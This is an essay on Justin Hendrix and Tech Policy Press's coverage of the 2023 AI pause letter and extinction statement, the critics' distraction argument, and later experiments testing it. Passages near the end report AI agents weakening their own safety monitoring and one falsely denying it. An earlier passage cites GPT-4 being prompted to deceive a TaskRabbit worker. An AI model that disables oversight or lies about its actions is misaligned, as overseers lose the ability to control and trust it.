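# Justin Hendrix and Tech Policy Press on the 2023 AI Pause Letter and Extinction Statement

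## What did the two statements say, and what is Tech Policy Press?

In the spring of 2023, two American nonprofits published warnings about artificial intelligence and collected signatures for them. In March, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence (the extinction statement) calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority. Newspapers covered both widely, and both drew objections, many from scholars who study the damage AI systems already do. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy, carried the views of some of those scholars. Its editor, Justin Hendrix, reported on the pause letter himself.

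### The pause letter

In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute described itself as a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It tries to avert existential risks, meaning risks that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Elon Musk's foundation was one of its backers. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused organisations and with experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, of Berkeley. The other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when they were asked to sign.

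The main demand of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that "all AI labs" immediately stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had launched on 14 March. Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by running large amounts of data through it, before customers use it, so a lab that complied could have kept selling its existing models. The institute confirmed in its FAQs that the pause would not affect existing products or most AI research. It added that only a very small pool of companies could carry out the training runs in question.

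The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In the FAQs, the Future of Life Institute proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power, and suggested that a pause could cover runs above some threshold, but did not name one. Outsiders could not easily have worked one out from GPT-4 itself, because OpenAI had departed from normal practice by withholding details of the model, as Akhil noted in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked sufficient "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (quoted by Meyer in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, 2023). His complaint was fair on this point, though he had an obvious interest in the matter.

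During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause also had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

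At the same time, the signatories wanted developers to help policymakers build a system of regulation. It would include new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQs that all this would take longer than six months. It hoped competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely.

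The letter supported its demand with four questions. Should people let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? The first concerns something that chatbots could already do in 2023, while the last two concern systems that nobody had yet built, and critics would treat these very differently. The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and replied, "That point is now."

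Accounts differ by a week on when the letter appeared. Its text is dated 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the AI institute Bengio directed at the time, dates his signature to 29 March. Hendrix covered the launch that same day in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (2023). The letter had circulated under embargo, but someone shared it on social media too early, and false names got onto the list of signatories.

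Hendrix put the number of signatures on the pause letter at more than 1,000 on 29 March. Two days later Akhil wrote of over 30,000 people, yet the Future of Life Institute gave 27,565 in a PDF of the letter made on 5 May. Akhil's newsletter figure may have included every submission, and the PDF only the names that staff had checked. By 21 September the institute was again claiming more than 30,000, and in August 2026 the counter on its page for the letter stood at 31,810. Its September press release called the signatories "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders", a generous description given that any visitor to the website could ask to be added. The FAQs of 31 March offer a more useful rough guide to professional opinion, with counts of over 1,500 professors and over 1,800 chief executives.

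### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research, supports other researchers and lobbies for regulation. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks was its director in 2023. The 22-word statement it released on 30 May reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It has no addressee and proposes no measures, so a reader cannot tell from the text whether the signatories wanted a pause, a licensing regime, more research money or an international treaty.

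The organisers left all that out on purpose. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might "open up discussion" and show experts how many of their colleagues shared the worry. Hendrycks gave the *New York Times* a more tactical reason, reported by Roose in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). He said the sentence had to unite people who disagreed about what could go wrong and what to do about it, and that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. He also told *Fortune*, according to Meyer, that with a longer text "people might object to small details". Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would prompt further thought about the missing policies.

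Some years later, the Center for AI Safety compared the two documents in its newsletter. It described its own statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, and the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame. The statement did well at building consensus. *AISN #28* (2023), the Center's review of the year, reported that the British prime minister had responded to the statement and that the president of the European Commission had quoted it in full in her State of the Union address. But achieving that consensus meant that a signature revealed very little, because scientists who wanted to halt the next generation of models signed the same sentence as executives who intended to build it.

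Musk, Bengio, Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter. Musk and Wozniak did not sign the extinction statement. The heads of the three leading AI companies, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed only the extinction statement. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Bengio. Hinton had worked at Google until May and, by Meyer's account, had held back from criticising any company while he was there. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement, and leaders from Meta had not.

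But the two lists of signatories overlapped, so they don't divide neatly into outsiders who wanted a halt and people at AI companies who did not. Bengio and Russell signed both statements. According to the Center for AI Safety's longer list of signatories, so did Max Tegmark, the physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Emad Mostaque, who was running his own AI company, Stability AI. Roose observed that the pause letter had few signatures from the leading labs, but one of them was that of Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who also signed the extinction statement.

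The press release gives no exact total of signatories for the extinction statement. Roose reported more than 350 on the day of release, and in June the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* put the number at "hundreds", from more than two dozen countries. The list was about a hundredth as long as the pause letter's, and its individual names were considerably more reliable because the organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact.

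### Present harms and existential risk

Researchers who worried about AI in early 2023 disagreed about which dangers deserved attention. AI ethics researchers study the harms of systems in use, such as discrimination, exploited labour and surveillance, and can point to people already hurt by them. Researchers of existential risk study the dangers of systems more capable than any yet built. Their evidence is necessarily indirect, and they argue that safeguards have to come before proof. Hendrycks made the comparison with pandemics, which the public had ignored until COVID-19. The Future of Life Institute insisted that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive", but many AI ethics researchers replied that in practice they competed. They argued that talk of extinction drew attention and regulation away from present harms (the distraction argument), and that it was a form of AI hype, which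 exaggerated what the technology could do and so helped its makers to sell it. The computational linguist Emily Bender, whose tweet Meyer quoted, wanted people to worry about the "real harms" that corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. The two groups were closer on remedies. The Center for AI Safety endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, for making developers legally liable and for letting humans override automated decisions. The pause letter's first footnote even cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues, next to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on existential risk from AI, but Bender was not won over.

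### Tech Policy Press and its editor

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press as a Texas nonprofit corporation, originally named Protego Press. They provided most of its initial funding themselves, with small donations from individuals. It later received foundation grants, including one from the Omidyar Network in 2022. On its website, Tech Policy Press says it covers "the intersection of technology and democracy" and seeks to advance a "pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy" through journalism, expert analysis and public discussion. In the text accompanying its podcast, *The Sunday Show*, it states its purpose more plainly as "to provoke new ideas, debate and discussion".

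The outlet's declared concerns include concentrated power, markets and labour, privacy and surveillance, geopolitics, racism and oppression, and elections, but not existential risk. AI ethics researchers were already working on most of the listed subjects, so one would expect the outlet to turn to them first for comment on an open letter about AI. This is only a loose expectation, because the list comes from the 2026 version of the site and the editors may have worded it differently in 2023.

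Tech Policy Press publishes reporting, analysis and opinion, much of it by outside policy experts, lawyers, technologists, advocates, academics and journalists. Under its current guidelines, it asks contributors for drafts of roughly 800 to 1,500 words, does not pay them, and requires them to disclose any affiliation or funding that readers might think relevant. It distinguishes analysis, which should give evidence and context on a policy debate, from "perspective", which should argue for a clear opinion.

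Hendrix is chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press. According to the biography on its site, *Justin Hendrix*, he spent over a decade at *The Economist*, partly as a vice president for business development and innovation, and then ran NYC Media Lab. It also lists current research and teaching posts at New York University's engineering school. He came to the subject from the media business and technology policy, and had no obvious stake in the quarrel between the two groups of AI researchers.

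Tech Policy Press has the usual policy that contributors' opinions are their own and do not necessarily reflect the views of the outlet, its board or its staff. Hendrix's article of 29 March 2023 carries a similar note that the views in it "are his own". A guest essay therefore represents only the guest's views, and even a piece by the editor is not an official position of the outlet. However, the guidelines leave the choice of what to publish to the editors' "sole editorial discretion", so if they chose mostly critics of the two statements over several months, that would be evidence of the editors' views too.

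## How did Hendrix report the pause letter?

Hendrix's article of 29 March 2023 is mostly reporting, with little argument of his own. He opened with the Future of Life Institute and its ties to Musk, named some better-known signatories, and quoted the letter's four questions and the sentence that follows them: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." He also quoted its call to step back from a race to build ever-larger "black-box" models, whose inner workings people cannot inspect or explain. He then reported what other people thought of the letter.

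### The comments on the letter

Hendrix quoted five people, but he gathered only some of the comments himself. Gary Marcus, a New York University researcher and entrepreneur, had told the news agency Reuters that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Emily Bender and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had posted their criticisms on Twitter. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, spoke to Tech Policy Press directly. Hendrix also quoted Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, but did not mention where or to whom Engler had made his comment.

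Marcus was the only one of the five whom Hendrix named as a signatory, and even he had reservations. Hendrix quoted the letter and the Future of Life Institute's website, but nobody from the institute. His selection therefore leaned towards the critics but not against regulation, since the critics supported a good deal of it.

Engler thought the letter would have been more credible if its hypotheticals had been "reasonably grounded in the reality" of large machine learning models. He probably meant the questions about nonhuman minds and losing control of civilisation, though the quotation doesn't specify. He also strongly endorsed letting independent outsiders examine and audit large models, which is one way to find out whether a hypothetical has any basis. He wanted them to check companies' claims, make safe use possible, and identify "the real emerging threats".

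Bender cared more about how the letter's language would help AI companies. She was glad the signatories had asked about propaganda and untruth, and she agreed with parts of the policy proposals, but she called the later questions "unhinged AI hype, helping those building this stuff sell it". She included the question about automating away all the jobs, which seems odd at first, because AI ethics researchers worry a great deal about work. Perhaps she objected to the word "all". Better evidence about future systems would not have answered her complaint in 2023, because she thought talk of superhuman machines was already helping companies sell their existing ones.

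Venkatasubramanian, by contrast, liked the idea of a pause but wanted a broader one. He told Tech Policy Press that it should cover systems already in use, come with a plan for what would happen next, and acknowledge both the harms AI was already causing and the safeguards others had proposed. "I don't see this letter doing any of this," he added. His criticism about the plan was a little harsh, since the signatories had at least listed what labs and governments should do. But he did disagree with the institute about systems in use, which it had deliberately left out of the pause.

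An evidence-based version of the letter might have satisfied Engler, and a wider pause might have satisfied Venkatasubramanian. Neither change would have addressed Bender's objection that the letter sounded like a sales pitch. But none of the three argued that governments should leave AI companies alone. Narayanan, who mainly criticized the letter over who would benefit from it, also wanted action on harms already occurring.

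The Future of Life Institute answered some of these objections in its FAQs two days later, too late for Hendrix's article. Its staff argued that AI systems were already competitive with humans at many tasks, and that many leading scientists considered artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match the best humans at almost any task, achievable. They conceded that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". They also cited 2022 research showing that a model for designing drugs could propose new biochemical weapons instead. Their other examples were OpenAI's account of how people could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep bots out, and a news report of a man's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

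With these cases, the institute had more than a hypothetical. But they involved misuse and manipulation, and they offer little direct support for the idea that machines might replace humanity. Engler's objection to the letter's most dramatic questions still had force in March 2023.

The institute's staff named present harms including discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers, and wrote that these "merit work to solve". Venkatasubramanian had found this acknowledgement lacking, but the staff put it in the FAQs rather than in the letter that tens of thousands of people signed.

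### The laws and frameworks beside the letter

About half of Hendrix's article covers public policy. He wrote that the United States had no federal AI regulation, but described two related federal documents. In January 2023, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released a framework for managing AI risks to people, organisations, society and the environment. The previous autumn, the White House science office had published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 73-page guide to protecting the public from automated systems.

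Hendrix picked out the part of the Blueprint that bears most directly on a pause. The Blueprint called for developers to test systems before release and monitor them afterwards, and said that they might have to hold a system back as a result or withdraw one already in use. The White House had already endorsed the principle, then, that some AI systems should stay off the market. Hendrix disclosed that Venkatasubramanian had helped write the Blueprint as an adviser to the science office. When Venkatasubramanian complained that the letter neglected existing proposals, he was partly defending his own work, although he was also unusually well placed to notice the omission.

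Hendrix then turned from guidance to law. Legislators in at least 17 American states had introduced general AI bills or resolutions in 2022, and Colorado, Illinois, Vermont and Washington had enacted them. He considered efforts abroad more significant. He expected the European Union to finish its AI Act that year. The act, as he summarized it from a Brookings report by Engler, would combine self-certification and government oversight for many kinds of high-risk system, require some systems to be transparent, and ban a few uses. The British government had published a white paper on AI regulation that day.

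Hendrix did not explain why he included all this in a story about an open letter. The letter could easily give the impression that governments had not begun to act, and he most likely wanted to correct it. The context also suited an outlet about technology policy, whose readers would want to know which institutions could act on the signatories' demands. Other journalists also included some of this context, but less of it. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) mentioned the British paper and the European negotiations.

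The two articles give different impressions of the British paper, though. GBH quoted the government's promise to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", while Hendrix quoted its warning that "public trust in AI will be undermined" unless someone dealt with the risks, including bias and discrimination. Both quotations are accurate, but someone who read only Hendrix would have thought the British government keener on regulation than it was.

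The comparison with existing policy also has a limit that Hendrix did not mention. As he described them, the existing measures dealt mainly with testing, releasing and using AI systems. The letter's central demand was a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and none of these measures would have stopped a company from training one. The signatories were asking for something new, even if they gave too little credit to what already existed. The institute also did not see the pause and existing policy as rivals. According to its FAQs, it had supported both the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act.

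### The false signatures

Hendrix ended with the list of signatories. He wrote that the letter, which warned about machines spreading untruth, had an "authenticity problem of its own". The Future of Life Institute had already removed several false signatures, including those of Sam Altman and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates. When Hendrix filed his article, the list still included a "massage therapist" named John Wick, the name of the assassin Keanu Reeves plays in a series of action films.

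During the week, PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a *Vice* report that the false signatories also included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Chinese President Xi Jinping.

The institute blamed the false signatures on the letter's early leak. It explained in the FAQs that people had added some individuals "incorrectly and maliciously" before its staff were ready to publish widely. It had since improved its checks, and it vouched for the names at the top of the list. This plausibly explains how the pranks happened, but not why anyone could add a name without confirmation. The false names embarrassed the organisers and made the early totals less reliable, but they had no bearing on whether Bengio and Russell, who really had signed, were right.

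Some genuine signatories were also hedging by then. The institute replied that not all of them agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", and that it had not expected full consensus. Marcus's comment to Reuters is a good example of this partial agreement.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors respond

On 31 March, Bender answered the letter at greater length with her colleagues Timnit Gebru, the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who had previously overseen ethical AI research at Google. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which the four had written together in 2021, criticised the biases and environmental impact of large language models. The letter cited the paper in its first footnote, and they did not welcome the citation.

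DAIR is a research institute that Gebru founded to study AI and its effects independently of the large technology companies. Its *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and that they follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. It therefore calls for regulation that concentrates on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

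They liked parts of the letter, as Bender had in her tweets. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their support for the letter's proposal on watermarks, which they had also made in the 2021 paper. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such recommendations and steered the debate towards imaginary "powerful digital minds".

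They named three dangers they considered more pressing, which PC Gamer reproduced: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build products that enriched a few; the spread of synthetic media, which reinforced oppression and polluted the supply of information; and the concentration of power in a small number of hands. They also rejected the letter's suggestion that society would have to adapt to the disruption AI would bring. They wrote that the race to build larger systems was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run" and attributed it to decisions people were making for profit.

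This last argument goes further than anything in Hendrix's article. The Future of Life Institute wanted to give society time to prepare for more powerful AI, while "Stochastic Parrots" questioned whether companies should be building it at all. The paper was in one respect more radical than the letter, since a six-month delay would leave the industry's goals unchanged.

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported Mitchell's more practical complaint that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", a rare point of agreement with Altman. She also called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

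The letter also cited Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who was harder to place in either camp. Her 2022 paper with Benjamin Bucknall, which the Future of Life Institute listed in the same footnote, treats current and near-term AI as a possible contributor to existential risk. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen such risks, and gave climate change as an example. On her view, a person could worry about human survival and still think the letter addressed the wrong systems.

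The statement was not a Tech Policy Press piece. Hendrix's article came out two days before it. Bender's publication list at the University of Washington dates the statement to 31 March and gives no outlet for it, although it gives Tech Policy Press as the outlet for an essay she co-wrote that August. Tech Policy Press does not seem to have republished the statement or discussed it at length that spring.

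### April and May at Tech Policy Press

Before the extinction statement, Tech Policy Press returned to the letter in depth only once, in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), a podcast interview with the technology columnist Brian Merchant. The outlet released 14 episodes between 2 April and 28 May, and its descriptions of them range from Cambridge Analytica to child safety and music recommendation. Several were about AI. Later guests included an American official whose agency was consulting on AI accountability, and two lawyers who had worked on a report about the harms of generative AI.

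Hendrix had invited Merchant because of a column in the *Los Angeles Times*, *Afraid of AI?* (2023), which appeared two days after the letter. Merchant's main theme was that fear helps AI companies sell their products, and Hendrix described himself and Merchant as "a couple of skeptics". Merchant was still pleased that a pause was "on the table now", though he acknowledged that many people had thought the proposal silly. He argued that governments could decide to pause, restrict or refuse the technology, and that people did not need to surrender those decisions to companies or machines. Like Venkatasubramanian, he distrusted the language around the letter but saw some use in its main demand.

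The interview also raised two of the central concerns in the "Stochastic Parrots" statement. Hendrix brought up Gebru's view that one of the biggest harms of language models comes from the claim that they have "human competitive intelligence". He also asked Merchant about workers in Africa who had earned less than $2 an hour helping to train filters for OpenAI, which Billy Perrigo had reported for *Time*.

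In May the outlet published *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), the full proceedings of a Senate hearing on AI rules. Altman and Marcus, both of whom the letter concerned, testified at the hearing. The transcript informed readers more than it commented on the pause.

### How the doubts about capability have aged

Engler's objection that the letter's hypotheticals had little to do with GPT-4 was reasonable in March 2023, when most people used it as a chatbot, but it is much weaker in December 2026. Companies have since turned language models into agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of these have gone beyond what their operators allowed. *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*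 (October 2026), described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety checks, including one that then falsely denied doing so.

These incidents fall far short of losing control of civilisation, and nobody has automated away all the jobs, so the letter's largest questions are still about the future. But Engler complained that these questions had no reasonable grounding in how large models worked, and there is now a published record of models evading the people in charge of them.

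Engler's recommendation has held up better than his objection. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. This is less than Engler asked for, because a company that hires its own auditor keeps some influence over who does the audit and what it covers. The commitments are also voluntary, and the auditors have not yet shown what they can find.

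Bender has not changed her mind. In May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab recorded the remark in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Bender (2026) argues that people mistake a collection of separate, purpose-built systems for one thing that can learn flexibly. Her examples include protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots.

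Bender is right that the best-known protein-folding programs are specialised tools, but her argument fails as a general account of AI in 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. An engineer used the same model to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026). This evidence goes against Bender's doubts about AI's capability, but it doesn't affect her case about who profits from talk of danger.

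Merchant was more cautious in 2023. He allowed that far more capable software might exist within ten years, but expected it to be "a similar variation on what's here now" and to stay within whatever guardrails people set. The capable software took about three years, and the guardrails have not always confined it. He also said people could simply decide to press pause, but that has turned out to require some technical work. According to Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so adequate tools probably did not exist yet.

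## What did Tech Policy Press publish after the extinction statement?

Hendrix wrote a full report on the pause letter the day it launched, but Tech Policy Press does not appear to have run a news article on the extinction statement. For 30 May, an online aggregator credits him only with a short post that called it "another sign-on statement" and named the companies whose executives had signed. "Another" sounds a little weary, but one word is not enough to tell what he thought of the risk.

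Tech Policy Press published its main response, a guest article titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (Burrell, 2023), on 6 June, a week after the statement. Jenna Burrell was director of research at Data & Society, a nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of technology, and had been a professor at Berkeley's School of Information. She quoted the statement in full, named Altman as a signatory, and mentioned the pause letter in passing as a "similar, if wordier" call. She did not name the Center for AI Safety or discuss its reasons for publishing the statement.

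### Burrell's argument

Burrell began with an older technology, "ubiquitous computing", the project of putting small computers and sensors into everyday surroundings. In a 2010 book on the subject, the computer scientist Paul Dourish and the industry veteran Genevieve Bell described a habit among technologists of fixating on a "proximate future" that is always just around the corner. By Burrell's account, they thought this habit distracted people from the present and absolved technologists of responsibility for it.

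She then compared the old promise with her own house. By 2023 the house had many of the promised devices, including a speaker that kept the shopping list and a tag for finding a child's favourite toy, but the chores and tedium remained, and the futurists had moved on to AI.

Burrell saw the extinction statement as a darker version of the same habit. She wrote that its "tone of maximal emergency" seemed "intent on drowning out other priorities and conversations about AI", such as racial bias in facial recognition, privacy violations and the exploitation of the workers who help build these systems. She argued that those problems had no easy solutions, especially none that put profit first. In her view, a distant threat was more convenient for people with money in AI because it created urgency but was "ultimately unfalsifiable". She suspected that Altman had signed partly with European regulation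 in mind.

Burrell also questioned the forecasters' track records. Hinton had once predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, but there was now a serious shortage of them. Musk had said self-driving cars would soon surpass human drivers, but documents from a Tesla whistleblower showed continuing safety problems. Burrell wanted people to compare such predictions with events and decide how far to trust the people who made them. She ended with the Wizard of Oz, who told his visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain. In her view, technology leaders who attributed great power to AI were likewise hiding how much power and wealth they stood to gain.

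The comparison with ubiquitous computing is weaker than Burrell made it sound. Dourish and Bell were writing about promises, and a promise of future convenience can easily excuse a present defect, but it is harder to see how a warning does. An executive who says his product might one day help kill everyone is inviting governments to inspect it now. Burrell's remark about the curtain may be an answer in Altman's case, but it fits Bengio and Russell poorly, because they were university scientists who had already asked for the most powerful training runs to stop.

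Burrell was right that nobody could refute the statement, because it gives no date or probability. But the same is true of a general warning about the next pandemic, and governments still prepare for pandemics. Some of the claims behind the worry can also be tested, such as whether AI systems evade their operators' controls, as OpenAI's agents have since done. Burrell's own examples of Hinton and Musk show that a technologist's forecast can be proved wrong publicly if it is specific enough. She could have asked the signatories for such forecasts.

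Of those two failures, only Hinton's had a direct bearing on the extinction statement, because Musk had signed only the pause letter. Hinton's record was a fair reason for caution in 2023, but it is less comforting now that general-purpose models can do research calculations in physics.

### The distraction argument

Burrell had company. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at Gebru's institute DAIR, argued in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* that talk of hypothetical risks distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". An essay in Noema added AI researchers to the list of people who might be distracted, and named mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse among the more pressing risks. None of these critics set the argument out step by step, but it needs something like the following:

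1. The public, regulators and funders can attend to only so many problems at once.
2. Talk of existential risk takes attention away from AI's present harms, and does not attract enough new interest in AI to make up the loss.
3. That attention would have done more good if it had stayed on present harms.
4. So prominent people should not promote extinction from AI as a global priority.

Few people would dispute that attention is limited, but whether existential risk takes it from present harms is a factual question, and Burrell's evidence was mainly the statement's tone. The statement's wording gives her little support. The signatories placed extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and the Center for AI Safety introduced the statement by mentioning a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". Attention to extinction could just as well have come at the expense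 of pandemics, or of subjects unrelated to safety. It could also have made people curious about AI's other dangers.

Whether the attention would have done more good elsewhere depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes and criticises a *Nature* editorial from that June, which contrasted "narratives about existential risks" with "actual risks". If extinction from AI is not an actual risk, time spent on it is mostly wasted, whatever it displaces. But in a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome such as human extinction if AI reached human level. Someone who accepts a figure near that could grant that present harms lose some attention and still think the warning worthwhile. Much of the disagreement over distraction is about this probability, which the critics seldom argued about directly.

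*Big Bang, Low Bar* also replies to *Nature* by asking why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. An individual reader has no good reason not to. It is harder for a legislature with a full calendar, because a month spent on hearings about one subject can't be spent on another.

### The Center for AI Safety's reply

Hendrycks gave much the same answer, saying that societies could manage several risks at once. Popular Science quoted him as calling it reckless either to prioritise present harms exclusively or to ignore them. The Center for AI Safety's press release of 30 May had called it "crucial" to address the harms that people around the world were already feeling.

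This was easy to say, but the organisation soon did something more concrete. In the week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorsed three ideas that other people had designed for AI's present effects. Two came from the AI Now Institute. One of these was legal liability for developers of general-purpose AI, who should not be able to pass all responsibility to their customers with a standard disclaimer. The other was regulation of such systems throughout their development, including the choice of training data, instead of only when somebody puts them to use. The last idea, that a person should be able to override a high-risk system's decision, came from the European Union's draft AI Act. (The Center's newsletter that week credited it to AI Now as well, apparently by mistake.)

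The Center explained how each measure would serve both causes. Liability would help people harmed by misinformation or biased algorithms, and would give companies a reason to think about safety before release. Scrutiny of training data could reduce bias and protect copyright holders. It might also prevent "goal misspecification", in which developers train a system to pursue a goal they didn't intend, and would slow the race for more capable models. A human overseer could correct a biased decision or shut down a dangerous system.

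Measures like these make it hard to claim that existential risk competes with present harms, because a legislator who passes one has worked on both. But the two agendas overlap only partly. A ban on police use of facial recognition would do almost nothing to prevent extinction, and a cap on computing power for training would do little for a worker whom a biased program has rejected. Where the agendas differ, someone still has to decide which comes first. The Center also gave up very little with its endorsement, and its staff were already preparing separate recommendations on the future effects of AI.

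### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have since tested part of the argument. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They found all the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

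Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

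On the whole, participants who had read headlines about catastrophe rated immediate risks no lower than the control group did, so the results do not support the idea that existential risk crowds out present harms in people's minds. The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third studies. In the first study, they also slightly raised the ratings for immediate harms. Across all groups in the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

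One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the larger third study, but that study had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect confined to them.

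The paper's title is therefore more definite than its results, in which Hoes and Gilardi found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks did "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems, which is about as much as the data support. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

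Two features of the study call for a more careful conclusion. Participants rated each risk on its own scale, so they could be very worried about all of them, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which stories fit on the front page. They also read only five headlines, while Burrell was worried about a whole news cycle. Still, her essay implied that a dramatic warning would drown out other concerns, and if that happened easily, a study of more than ten thousand people would probably have found a clearer sign of it.

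### Governments and funders

The experiments provide no direct evidence about legislators, who were the critics' greater concern. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the Zurich result as evidence against a simple kind of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

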